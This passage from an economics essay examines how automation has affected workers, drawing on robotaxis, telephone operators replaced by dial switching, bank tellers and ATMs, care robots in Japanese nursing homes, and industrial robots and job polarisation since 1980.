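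Evidence from Uber's arrival gives some support to restriction. Abraham and colleagues found that in cities that limited the number of taxis, other than New York, low-earning incumbent drivers lost no income after Uber arrived, and high earners lost only about a third as much as elsewhere. However, those limits didn't apply to Uber. Taxis had been scarce in these cities, so Uber may have attracted passengers who previously couldn't find one. New York is a closer comparison because it also set strict requirements for Uber's drivers. Fewer newcomers joined there than in other cities with limits, and incumbents' earnings rose.

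A limit on robotaxis would protect the number of driving jobs much better than it would protect drivers' pay. It would preserve trips for human drivers, but higher hourly pay would then attract more drivers to share those trips, because signing up for Uber and Lyft is still easy in most cities. To protect pay as well, a city would have to limit new drivers, which would shut out laid-off workers who turn to driving.

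Atlanta's proposed fee would have a smaller effect. If Waymo added the full $1 to its fares, the break-even wage in the half-hour trip above would rise by $2 an hour. With 200 cars each giving 24 rides a day, the fund would at first collect between $0.9 million and $1.8 million a year, enough to give 175 to 350 drivers $5,000 each. It would grow with Waymo's fleet, so it would have the most money when the most drivers needed help. The city would still have to decide who counts as displaced, which is difficult because so many drivers quit within a year anyway.

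## Telephone operators and bank tellers

Robotaxis are too new to show what happens to drivers ten years after a machine takes over their work, but automation reached telephone operators and bank tellers much earlier. Machines took over operators' main task of connecting calls and tellers' main task of handling cash. American cities lost about half of their young operators soon after the machines arrived, while the number of bank tellers kept growing for decades after the first cash machines.

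The telephone operators' case dates from well before the last fifty years, the period that most wage data cover. It is still the clearest evidence on a service job that a machine eliminated, because the machine did exactly what the operators had done and arrived in each city on a known date.

### From switchboard to dial

In 1920 most American callers spoke to an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all operators were white women born in the United States, and most were 25 or younger. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many women did the job at some point. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that nearly 14 per cent of white women born in the United States around 1900 did.

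Connecting calls by hand got harder as the network grew. An exchange with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 50 million if N is 10,000, and in a large city one call might pass through several operators. With mechanical switching, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to complete the circuit. In the break-even formula, a larger network raised the hours of labour per call and so lowered the wage at which operators could compete with the machines. AT&T therefore recommended the machines for large cities first.

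Inventors had a working automatic switching system by the 1890s, but AT&T only began to adopt it in the late 1910s. In separate research on the delay, Feigenbaum and Gross found that nearly every other activity in the company depended on the operators, so AT&T had to reorganise before automation became profitable. Dial service reached 32 per cent of the company's telephones by 1930, 60 per cent by 1940 and all of them only in 1978.

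National totals did not show the dial's effect on operators at first. The telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than dial equipment spread. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000. The share of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. The remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, was harder and went to older, more experienced operators.

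### Comparing cities that switched at different times

Feigenbaum and Gross used differences in when similar cities got dial service to isolate its effect. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in December 1924, for example, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. They took the dates from AT&T's archive and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and concentrated on 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

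They then compared changes in these cities with changes elsewhere, as Berger and colleagues did for Uber, and allowed large and small cities to follow different trends because AT&T automated the large ones first.

Feigenbaum and Gross report that the number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, reproduced their estimates, which average −0.62 in logarithms, or a fall of 46 per cent. The published range therefore probably comes from reading logarithms as percentages.

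Arora's main criticism is that the published estimates adjust for each city's population in the same census year as the job count. Operator jobs were already growing unusually fast in the cities that were about to switch, which suggests that these cities differed from the others before the machine arrived. Because a growing city gains people and operators together, the adjustment hides most of that difference. When Arora used population and women's employment from 1910 instead, the estimated fall shrank to about 36 per cent and became less robust.

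The dial clearly eliminated operators' jobs under either method. If the earlier growth would otherwise have continued, it eliminated more jobs than these estimates suggest. Arora rechecked only the number of operators, not what happened to the women.

### What became of the operators

Researchers usually follow people from one census to the next by name, birthplace and year of birth. This fails for most young women of the period, who took a husband's surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their relatives. If someone had attached a 1920 census entry under a woman's maiden name and a 1930 entry under her married name to the same relative, the researchers could link the two.

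The researchers started with about 157,000 operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses and could follow about 27,500 of them for ten years. Women with descendants interested in genealogy are not a random sample, so the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women they had found less often. The chance of finding a woman did not depend on whether her city had switched to dial.

For most operators they also followed several working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. The effect of the dial is then

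(operators − neighbours, in cities that switched) − (operators − neighbours, in cities that did not)

Comparing operators with their neighbours removes the effect of anything that hit all working women in a city, such as a local slump. The second bracket removes the usual differences between operators and other women.

| Age at the first census | Still operators ten years later, without the dial | Effect of the dial on still being an operator | Effect on having any job |
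| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–20 | About 17% | −5 points | −3 to −4 points |
| 21–25 | About 25% | −7 to −8 points | About −3 points, unclear |
| 26 and over | About 40% | −12 to −14 points | About −7 points |

Most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, so the dial telephone did them little harm. Older operators had more often made a career of the job. More than half of the older operators who lost their jobs because of the dial had apparently stopped working altogether ten years later. Some may have married and left by choice, but the evidence for that is weak.

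Few operators moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a private switchboard. Among those who still worked, the dial raised the chance of ending up in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. In cities without the dial, former and current operators worked in occupations that paid about 8 per cent more than their neighbours' did. The dial removed roughly three-quarters of that advantage.

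These pay figures are medians for women in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record wages. They do not show pay cuts within an occupation. A survey of 78 displaced operators by the Women's Bureau, part of the US Department of Labor, suggests that such cuts were common. After a year, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

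### What became of the women who would have been operators

Feigenbaum and Gross also studied the young women who reached working age after their city had switched to dial telephones. The switch removed jobs that would have employed about 0.66 per cent of all white American-born women aged 16 to 25 in these cities, yet the share of these women with a job barely changed, rising by 0.03 percentage points.

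This is the study's most encouraging result, but its margin of error is more than 0.8 points either way, so it doesn't firmly rule out that employment fell by as much as the number of lost jobs. Growth in particular occupations strengthens the case that other jobs replaced the lost ones. The table shows how each occupation's share of all jobs held by these women changed, in percentage points.

| Job | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
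| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |

Shares must add up to 100%, so when one occupation's share falls, the share in other jobs must rise. But if the women had spread across other jobs in the usual proportions, restaurant work would have gained 0.06 percentage points and typing 0.18, and both gained much more. Beauty parlours also gained a little.

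The two main routes out of operating were typing and secretarial work, which paid about as much, and restaurant work, which paid less. The youngest women mostly took the restaurant jobs. Typical pay in the occupations where young women worked fell by about 1 per cent, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 2 per cent. That figure is an average over all working young women, and only about 15 in 1,000 of them had lost an operating job, so if the estimate is right, the loss to each of those women was substantial.

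Demand for telephone calls did little to create these jobs. AT&T usually raised its rates when it introduced the dial, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. The new jobs came from other employers, and most of the growth in typing and secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed such workers in the same city. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company to hire young women.

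A sharp rise in applicants could also have pushed down pay in these occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this in the 1940 census, but they couldn't rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

The recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment fell after the switch in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and new jobs replaced fewer of the lost ones in cities dominated by manufacturing, which mostly employed men. Office work was expanding nationally, and offices wanted to hire young white women with some high school education. A landscaper without a high school diploma who loses work to a robot today has no equally obvious line of work to move into.

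### How more branches saved tellers' jobs

Cash machines dispense money and take deposits, which used to be a bank teller's most common tasks. American banks installed the first ones in the 1970s and many more from the mid-1990s. The economist James Bessen made tellers a famous example of an occupation that survived automation. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he explains that the machines made each branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for customers.

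In the average urban market, the number of tellers needed to run a branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. The number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. For every 100 branches at the start:

- Before: 100 × 20 = 2,000 tellers
- After: 143 × 13 = 1,859 tellers

The machines removed 700 jobs from the original branches, and the new branches created 559. That made up for 80 per cent of the loss, leaving about 7 per cent fewer tellers. Keeping all 2,000 jobs would have required 54 per cent more branches. Demand can have a much larger effect. Bessen notes that in the 19th century power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew. Output had to rise more than fiftyfold for that to happen.

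The number of tellers nationwide rose slightly. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), citing Bessen's data, gives totals of 500,000 in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 to 352,000. These figures cover different years from the branch figures and include places outside cities. Bessen pieced them together from scattered sources, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) points out, so the 5 per cent rise in tellers may not mean much.

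A stable number of tellers also doesn't show that the machines had no effect. US employment grew by more than a quarter between 1985 and 2002, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. According to the University of Michigan Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970. Their number therefore grew by about two-thirds between 1970 and 1985, but by only 5 per cent between 1985 and 2002.

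Bessen's figures also don't prove that cash machines caused banks to open branches. He has only a national trend, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities because telephone companies automated them at different times. Congress lifted most limits on banking across state lines in 1994, so banks might have opened many of the new branches even without cash machines. In that case, the machines eliminated more teller jobs than the totals show.

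### Whether selling and advice raised tellers' pay

Bessen also argues that tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable. With less cash to count, tellers could get to know customers, especially owners of small businesses, and sell them profitable services. Banks called this "relationship banking". Under Autor and Thompson's theory, losing the simple part of the job should have raised tellers' pay and made the job harder to enter.

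Bessen gives no figures for tellers' pay, and current figures don't suggest that it has improved much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports a median of $43,030 a year in May 2025, 16 per cent below the median of $50,980 for all occupations. The best-paid tenth of tellers earned more than $49,680, a threshold still below the all-occupation median. Banks still ask for a high school diploma and train new tellers briefly on the job. Tellers may recommend a loan or a savings product, but they pass interested customers to other staff.

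These figures could leave out some of the people who gained most, since a teller who moves to a sales job is no longer counted as a teller. The Bureau's list of similar occupations shows how much more such moves might pay.

| Occupation | Usual education for entry | Median pay, 2025 | Compared with tellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan officer | Bachelor's degree | $76,690 | +78% |
| Bookkeeping clerk | Some college | $50,670 | +18% |
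| Customer service representative | High school diploma | $44,770 | +4% |
| Receptionist | High school diploma | $38,010 | −12% |
| Cashier | None | $32,880 | −24% |

Some tellers become loan officers. But the occupations on this list that pay considerably more usually require more education than a teller's job does, so tellers don't automatically move into advisory jobs when their bank shifts towards advice.

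Tellers' pay has risen quickly in the last few years. MyFuture's *Tellers* gives a median of $37,640 alongside the official projection for 2023 to 2033, and Salary by Occupation gives $39,340 for May 2024. The 2025 median is 14 per cent above the MyFuture figure, a much larger rise than in consumer prices. But the increase came decades after cash machines arrived, while banks were cutting teller jobs. The remaining work may have become more demanding, or banks may be hiring fewer beginners.

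### Why the number of tellers fell after all

The number of bank tellers has fallen since 2010, which people usually leave out when they cite tellers as proof that machines don't destroy jobs. The table combines several sources, so small differences between years may not be real, but this fall is far too large to be an error. The 2016 figure comes from CareerPlanner's copy of an older official page.

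| Year | Tellers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | Just under 300,000 | Ford School |
| 1985 | 500,000 | Econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | Econlife |
| 2010 | About 600,000 | Ford School |
| 2016 | 502,700 | CareerPlanner |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The Bureau attributes the decline largely to online and mobile banking. Cash machines took over a task inside the branch, which made branches cheaper to run and encouraged banks to open more. But a customer who deposits a cheque with a phone doesn't need to visit a branch. *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, from the recruitment-testing company eSkill, cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19 per cent fewer US branches in 2024 than in 2014.

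The number of tellers fell by about 33 per cent between 2016 and 2025. If the number of branches fell by 19 per cent over roughly the same period, the number of tellers per branch must have fallen by about 17 per cent (0.81 × 0.83 is about 0.67). In Bessen's period, new branches offset most of the jobs lost at each branch. Now branches and tellers per branch are both falling, and closures account for about half of the decline in teller jobs.

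The objection that the story stops too early is therefore right that teller jobs later declined. But a different technology seems to have caused most of that decline, so Bessen's explanation of how cash machines affected tellers in the earlier period can still hold. The delay also mattered to workers, because someone who became a teller at 25 in 1985 could have spent most of a career in an occupation that wasn't shrinking.

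But cheaper branches protected tellers' jobs only as long as customers wanted branches. Robotic mowers could similarly help landscapers for a while if cheaper mowing led more households to pay for a tidy garden and people still did the edging and pruning.

The Bureau expects the number of tellers to fall by another 13 per cent by 2035, partly because video kiosks will let one teller serve customers at several branches. The fall may well be larger. In 2016 the Bureau projected a loss of 41,700 jobs over ten years, but 163,500 were lost in the first nine. The new projection implies a decline of about 1.4 per cent a year, while the recent rate has been more than 4 per cent.

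Even so, banks can make most of these cuts by not replacing people who leave, as landscaping firms can. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year, six times the number of jobs it expects to disappear annually. A telephone exchange couldn't shrink gradually because it needed a full crew until it switched to dial. High turnover among operators helped only if the company filled vacancies with temporary staff before the switch. A slow decline instead hurts people who would have entered the occupation, as in trucking, but most of the young women who missed out on operating jobs seem to have found other work.

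## Care workers and robots in Japanese nursing homes

Bank tellers kept their jobs for as long as customers wanted more branches. Demand is even stronger in Japanese nursing homes, which cannot find enough people to look after their residents. Care work is physical and poorly paid, like landscaping, and robots do only small parts of it. Economists have measured what happened to staff at homes that bought robots.

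The main study, *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), uses a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes. About 26 per cent of the homes had at least one robot.

| Type of robot | Share of homes, 2017 | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | 14.9% | Alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help |
| Lifting aid | 7.7% | Helps a worker move someone, for example from bed to wheelchair |
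| Mobility aid | 5.3% | Helps residents move around, use the toilet or bathe |
| Communication | 2.8% | Keeps residents company |

A monitoring robot is typically a camera or a bed pad with sensors, and it saves staff some of the rounds they make at night to check on residents. In a government survey, 32 per cent of workers who had used one said they visited residents' rooms less often. A lifting aid reduces strain on the worker's back but doesn't necessarily save time. Workers wear some of these aids, and in a government trial in 40 homes, staff said that the ones they didn't wear took time to use.

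The studies report the subsidies for robots but not the prices that homes paid. In 2017 the subsidy typically covered half the price, up to ¥100,000 (about $1,000), so a home buying a ¥200,000 robot received the maximum. That price equals about 207 hours of work at care workers' average hourly pay of ¥965. If the robot lasts five years and costs nothing to run, it pays for itself by saving about seven minutes of work a night, or half that with the subsidy. A sensor that replaces one or two short visits a night could be worth buying even where wages are low.

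### A shortage that does little to raise pay

In 2024, 29.3 per cent of Japan's population was 65 or older. Officials projected a shortage of about 380,000 care workers by 2025, and more recently projected a shortage of 570,000 by 2040. Care employers have about twice as many vacancies per applicant as Japanese employers in general.

Care workers' average hourly pay in 2017 was only 7 per cent above the average minimum wage of ¥902, despite a shortage of workers that should push pay up. One likely reason is that the government sets the same fees for publicly insured care in every home, so a home that wants to pay more can't charge more. The fees therefore limit pay much as the cost of a replacement machine would, although no machine can do the whole job.

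Besides low pay, back pain leads some care workers to leave. Among those who had left their jobs, 14.3 per cent gave it as a reason. Robots that make the work easier could help homes keep staff without raising wages.

### Separating the robots from the homes that buy them

Homes with robots had 18 per cent more care workers than homes without, but they also had more residents, who were frailer on average. These homes were also more likely to employ a personnel manager and to report raising pay to keep staff. The raw difference therefore shows little about how the robots affected staffing.

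To isolate the robots' effect, Eggleston and colleagues used regional subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures helped homes buy robots, while others started later or planned fewer. By 2017 these plans ranged from no robots to 1.16 per nursing home. Local labour markets looked similar in prefectures with and without subsidies. If the subsidies affected staffing only by leading more homes to buy robots, then

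effect of a robot = (difference in staffing linked to subsidies) / (difference in robot ownership linked to subsidies)

One more planned robot per home raised the share of homes with a robot by 43 percentage points. The published results imply that it also raised the number of care workers by about 0.12 log points. Dividing 0.12 by 0.43 gives the effect of having a robot, about 0.28 log points.

The researchers report this as 28 per cent more care workers, alongside 39 per cent more nurses. As in the study of telephone operators, these figures are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to exact percentages. Regular employees have permanent contracts and mostly work full-time, while non-regular employees have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits.

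| Staff | Adjusted comparison of homes | Estimate from subsidies | 95% confidence interval for that estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All care workers | +4% | +32% | +14% to +53% |
| Regular care workers | +3% | −8% | −27% to +17% |
| Non-regular care workers | +8% | +189% | +108% to +301% |
| All nurses | +7% | +47% | +15% to +88% |
| Regular nurses | +7% | 0% | −20% to +25% |
| Non-regular nurses | +4% | +119% | +31% to +267% |

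All the growth was in non-regular jobs. The number of regular care workers may not have changed, but the study's results don't rule out a drop of a quarter.

The estimated increase is hard to believe. It implies that a robot would raise the average number of non-regular care workers in a home from about 12 to about 35, which a few bed sensors are unlikely to do. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that the adjusted comparison gives too low an estimate because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is plausible, but the subsidy estimate also depends on what else the researchers hold constant. The subsidy estimate for regular and non-regular care workers combined is negative, though very imprecise, without any adjustment, and it becomes clearly positive only after they adjust for the number and frailty of residents.

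Prefectures also paid for the robots from a fund that could support other improvements in care. The researchers adjust for recruitment and building subsidies, but prefectures that were keen on robots may have helped their nursing homes in ways the data don't record. The study is therefore decent evidence that early robots did not reduce the number of people employed, but it can't reliably show how many jobs they added.

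### More people, but perhaps not more work

The survey did not record hours worked. A home that replaces one full-time worker with two people working 20 hours a week each has more staff but no more labour. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that robots may have left the total amount of work unchanged.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), an earlier version of the study, estimated that robots reduced the share of a home's revenue spent on wages by 7.7 percentage points. Suppose wages had taken 65 per cent of revenue and revenue stayed the same. A fall to 57.3 per cent would cut the wage bill by about 12 per cent. With 26 per cent more employees, the published estimate for all staff, pay per person would fall by about 30 per cent. Shorter hours are the most natural explanation for much of that drop. These estimates are all imprecise, but they don't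 suggest that homes were paying for much more work.

Part-time work often suits the people who do it. More than 60 per cent of the non-regular nurses and care workers in homes for long-term residents did not want to become regular employees. Monitoring robots may have made it easier to divide the work into short shifts, although the study doesn't test this.

### Whether hourly pay fell

The 2021 version also estimated that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly pay by about 22 per cent. The study has no data on hours, so it can't show whether nurses earned less per hour or worked fewer hours. The version published in August 2026 doesn't estimate the effect on pay.

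The researchers' main explanation for the 22 per cent fall in nurses' monthly wages is that monitoring robots reduced the need for night shifts. They also suggest that more nurses may have taken part-time regular posts. A typical nurse on a monthly wage earned about ¥330,000, so the fall comes to about ¥73,000 a month. If hours also fell by 22 per cent, hourly pay did not change.

If a nurse gets an extra ¥10,000 for each night shift (an invented figure), she would have to give up about seven a month to lose ¥73,000. That is a lot of shifts, so some nurses probably also worked shorter hours, or the estimate is too high. The adjusted comparison of homes showed no clear link between robots and regular nurses' monthly pay.

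Care workers matter more here because their job is easier to enter and pays less. Eggleston and colleagues estimated that robots lowered pay by about 3 per cent for care workers on monthly wages and 6 per cent for those on hourly wages, but neither result is statistically significant. They point out that pay had little room to fall because it was already close to the minimum wage. This is convincing for hourly workers but less so for monthly workers, who typically earned about ¥268,000, or roughly ¥1,600 an hour over a 165-hour month. Their pay could have fallen a long way before reaching the legal minimum, and there is no clear sign that it fell.

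### Retention and the quality of care

About a third of the homes reported in 2017 that keeping staff was a problem. Eggleston and colleagues estimate that robots made homes 26 percentage points less likely to report this problem (confidence interval about 2 to 50 points). But they found no clear change in the rate at which care workers left. Managers may have noticed an improvement that one year of turnover figures is too noisy to show, or they may have felt less pressure because part-time staff were easier to find.

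*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) followed the same homes over time, which the 2017 survey couldn't do, by surveying them in 2020 and again in 2022. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*, 265 homes answered both times.

The average home already had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that doubling this number was associated with 3 per cent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. Fewer employees quit as homes added robots, and most of the drop was among non-regular workers. These correlations may not be causal, because a home that is doing well may both buy robots and hire people. An increase of about one person is still much easier to believe than the 2017 estimate, although adding robots is not the same as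 buying a first one.

The later study also found that as homes bought more robots, the robots did a larger share of lifting, mobility and communication work, and caregivers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. Homes with more robots used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. However, mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to move around more.

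In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay rises when the work left after automation requires more expertise. Job growth in the nursing homes was strongest among part-time, less experienced workers, which suggests that robots made care work easier to enter. Lifting takes strength more than training, so a robot that lifts residents allows physically weaker people to do the job. This helps newcomers but gives nursing homes little reason to pay their existing staff more.

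### Why the robots did not replace the staff

None of these robots can look after a resident alone. A sensor can report that someone has fallen, but a person still has to come and help. So a family can't replace care workers with a cheap sensor the way a household can replace a gardener with a robotic mower.

Homes also had plenty of use for any time they saved. Homes for long-term residents were about 97 per cent full, so they had little room to take in more people, but they could give each resident more attention or fill gaps in the staff rota. No one lost a job when a robot did the work of an unfilled post.

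When a robot makes mowing cheaper, competition forces other contractors to cut their prices, which puts pressure on their workers' pay. A nursing home with robots can't undercut its neighbours because the government sets its fees. It competes on location and quality instead, so it has a reason to spend any savings on better care. All the homes in the study were also non-profits. But the government could lower the fees to pass the savings on to taxpayers, and homes would then have to cut costs.

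The rules on staff numbers probably mattered less. Homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, so the average long-term home, with 62 residents, needs 21. These homes had about 50, counting part-timers, so most could have cut staff considerably without breaking the rule.

| Condition | Nursing homes | Lawn care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot does only part of the job | Yes | Yes for a gardener who also prunes and plants, no for someone who only mows |
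| Demand exceeds the supply of workers | Yes, and residents can't do without care | Partly: firms report shortages, but customers can mow their own lawns |
| The government fixes the price | Yes | No |
| A rule sets a minimum number of staff | Yes, but most homes are well above it | No |
| The customer can buy the robot and drop the worker | No | Yes |

Lawn care therefore at least partly shares the conditions that concern the work itself, but not the ones that keep competition from lowering prices. The closest match to a nursing home is a contractor with unfilled vacancies and a fixed-price contract for a university campus. It can use robots to cover for the missing workers and keep everyone else at the same pay until the contract comes up for renewal, when a competitor with robots can offer a lower price.

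## Office, factory and service workers since 1980

Automation can affect pay even in jobs that machines can't do, because displaced workers look for work elsewhere and customers who save money spend it on other things. For most of the last fifty years, automation affected landscapers, cleaners and cooks mainly in this indirect way. Computers and industrial robots took over work in offices and factories, and many people who might have done that work took low-paid service jobs instead. Wage data for the period are therefore much better evidence of how service workers fare when machines do other people's work than of how they would fare if robots did their own jobs.

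### Why middle-paid jobs went first

Since about 1980, American employment has shifted away from production and clerical jobs, which paid middling wages. Managerial, professional and technical jobs grew, as did low-paid service jobs, as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) describe in *Tasks At Work*. Economists call this pattern polarisation, meaning faster growth in employment and pay at the top and bottom of the wage scale than in the middle.

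Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, found the same shift in employment in 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, the share of workers in middle-paid occupations fell by about 9 percentage points, while the best-paid occupations gained nearly 6 points and the lowest-paid nearly 4. Pay did not always follow the same pattern. Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg (2009), in *Revisiting the German Wage Structure*, found that the lowest-paid workers in West Germany fell further behind middle earners in the 1990s, and attributed this mostly to changes in labour supply and in institutions such as unions.

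The usual explanation for the loss of middle-paid jobs is that computers took over their tasks. Until recently, a programmer had to spell out every step of a task, so computers did work that follows explicit rules, such as adding up accounts or repeating a weld in the same place. Economists call these tasks routine because their rules are easy to write down, whether or not the work is dull. Bookkeepers, clerks and assembly workers did most of them and earned middling wages.

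Cleaning a cluttered room requires much less schooling than bookkeeping, but it was far harder to program. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and David Autor applied this idea to automation. A gardener can see which branch to cut but would struggle to write down a rule for it. The work of professionals who solve unfamiliar problems was hard to automate for a similar reason, and computers often made them more productive.

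### The growth of low-paid service jobs

In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), Autor and David Dorn studied how this affected people without a college education. They defined service workers as people who help or care for others, including cleaners, cooks, security guards, home health aides and gardeners.

Service occupations accounted for about 10 per cent of all hours worked in the United States in 1980 and 13 per cent in 2005. Among workers with no college education, the share rose from about 13 to 20 per cent. The real hourly pay of service workers without a college education rose by about 11 per cent over the same period, while pay in several other low-skilled occupations stagnated or fell.

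To find out whether computers caused this, Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets. They scored each occupation with an index of how routine it was:

routine index = ln(routine tasks) − ln(manual tasks) − ln(abstract tasks)

A hypothetical clerk who scores 6 for routine tasks, 2 for manual and 2 for abstract has an index of 0.41. A cleaner who scores 2, 6 and 1 has an index of −1.10. Autor and Dorn classed the third of employment with the highest index values as routine, then calculated the share of each area's employment that was routine in 1980.

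Areas that started with more routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs. Pay in these areas also grew faster at both ends of the scale. An area's jobs in 1980 might already have reflected some other trend, so Autor and Dorn also predicted its routine work from its industries in 1950, long before offices had personal computers, and found the same pattern.

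They explain the rise in service pay by what customers want. Computers make manufactured goods cheaper, but a cheaper television is a poor substitute for a haircut or a clean office, so people spend some of what they save on services. This explanation requires a low enough demand elasticity between goods and services in the first section's formula for relative pay. Otherwise, customers could respond to cheaper goods by buying more of them and fewer services.

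An 11 per cent rise is only about 0.4 per cent a year. Some of it may also reflect a change in who did the work, since a former machinist with 20 years' experience might earn more as a security guard than a teenager would.

### What pushes service pay down and what pushes it up

Displaced office and factory workers lower service pay by competing for service jobs, and richer customers raise it by increasing demand. Pay also depends on what other jobs service workers could take, an influence economists usually call the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

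Suppose a gardener and a factory worker both earn $20 an hour. New equipment lets the factory worker produce 50 per cent more, and competition between factories for workers raises pay there to $30. If the gardener can get a factory job, customers will have to pay close to $30 or do without a gardener. Gardening becomes more expensive and gardeners earn more, though they are no more productive than before.

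New factory equipment can raise or lower a gardener's pay, depending on how it affects factory employment. It can raise pay only if the factory is hiring, because factory work is the gardener's alternative. If the equipment replaces factory workers instead of making them more productive, that alternative gets worse, and the former factory workers may compete for gardening jobs.

A simple formula combines these pressures. Write d for the percentage growth in demand for service workers at a given wage, and s for the growth in the number willing to work at that wage. If e_D and e_S measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay, then for small changes

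percentage change in pay = (d − s)/(e_D + e_S)

The table sets both elasticities to 1. Its figures are invented.

| What happens | d | s | Pay | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many displaced workers arrive, demand grows a little | +4% | +10% | −3% | +7% |
| Many displaced workers arrive, demand grows strongly | +13% | +10% | +1.5% | +11.5% |
| Workers find better alternatives, demand grows a little | +2% | −4% | +3% | −1% |

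Service jobs grow in the first two rows, but pay falls in the first and rises in the second. Growth in low-paid jobs therefore doesn't show whether automation elsewhere helped or hurt the people in them. Between 1980 and 2005, service jobs and pay both rose, which fits the second row. Demand for service workers seems to have grown slightly more than the supply.

Pay data for shorter periods fit less well with the idea that computers steadily raised pay at the bottom relative to the middle. Low-paid workers rarely gained on middle-paid workers from 1980 to 2016, apart from a burst in the late 1990s, according to Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted*. Computers spread throughout those years, so something else must have determined much of the timing of these gains. Possible causes include the federal minimum wage, which Congress left at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by more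 than 40 per cent, and unemployment, which was unusually low in the late 1990s. The evidence that computers moved employment towards service jobs is considerably stronger than the evidence that they raised pay in those jobs.

### Industrial robots

Most of the best evidence on robots comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers used 38 per cent of the robots.

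Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets according to how many robots their industries were likely to adopt:

exposure = sum over industries of (local share of employment × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

In a hypothetical example, carmaking employs 20 per cent of workers in one town and 2 per cent in another. If carmakers add ten robots per thousand of their workers and no other industry adds any, exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers in the first town and 0.2 in the second.

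An American industry might buy robots for a reason that also affects its workers, such as a labour dispute. The researchers therefore measured each industry's use of robots with data from European countries ahead of the United States in using them. They then examined how pay and employment changed in areas more exposed to robots. The table shows their estimates for one more robot per thousand workers.

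| | Local effect | National effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Share of people with a job | −0.39 percentage points | −0.2 percentage points |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | About 3.3 |

The national losses are smaller because robots in Detroit make cars cheaper for people in Phoenix. A comparison between cities can't measure this benefit, since every city receives it. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate it with a model of trade between areas, so the national figures come less directly from the data than the local ones.

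A 0.42 per cent pay cut costs someone earning $20 an hour about 8 cents an hour. The number of robots per thousand American workers rose from 0.38 in 1993 to about 1.8 in 2017, according to figures in Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), *Automation and Polarization*. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowered wages by the same 0.42 per cent, robots reduced average wages by about 0.6 per cent over those 24 years. The loss was much larger for the workers they displaced, most of whom did routine manual work.

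Robots also reduced employment in construction, shops and personal services, which used hardly any robots. Laid-off factory workers spend less locally, and some compete with service workers for jobs. A landscaper in a town that makes cars faces the situation in the first row of the previous table, possibly with falling demand as well.

### Objections to the robot estimates

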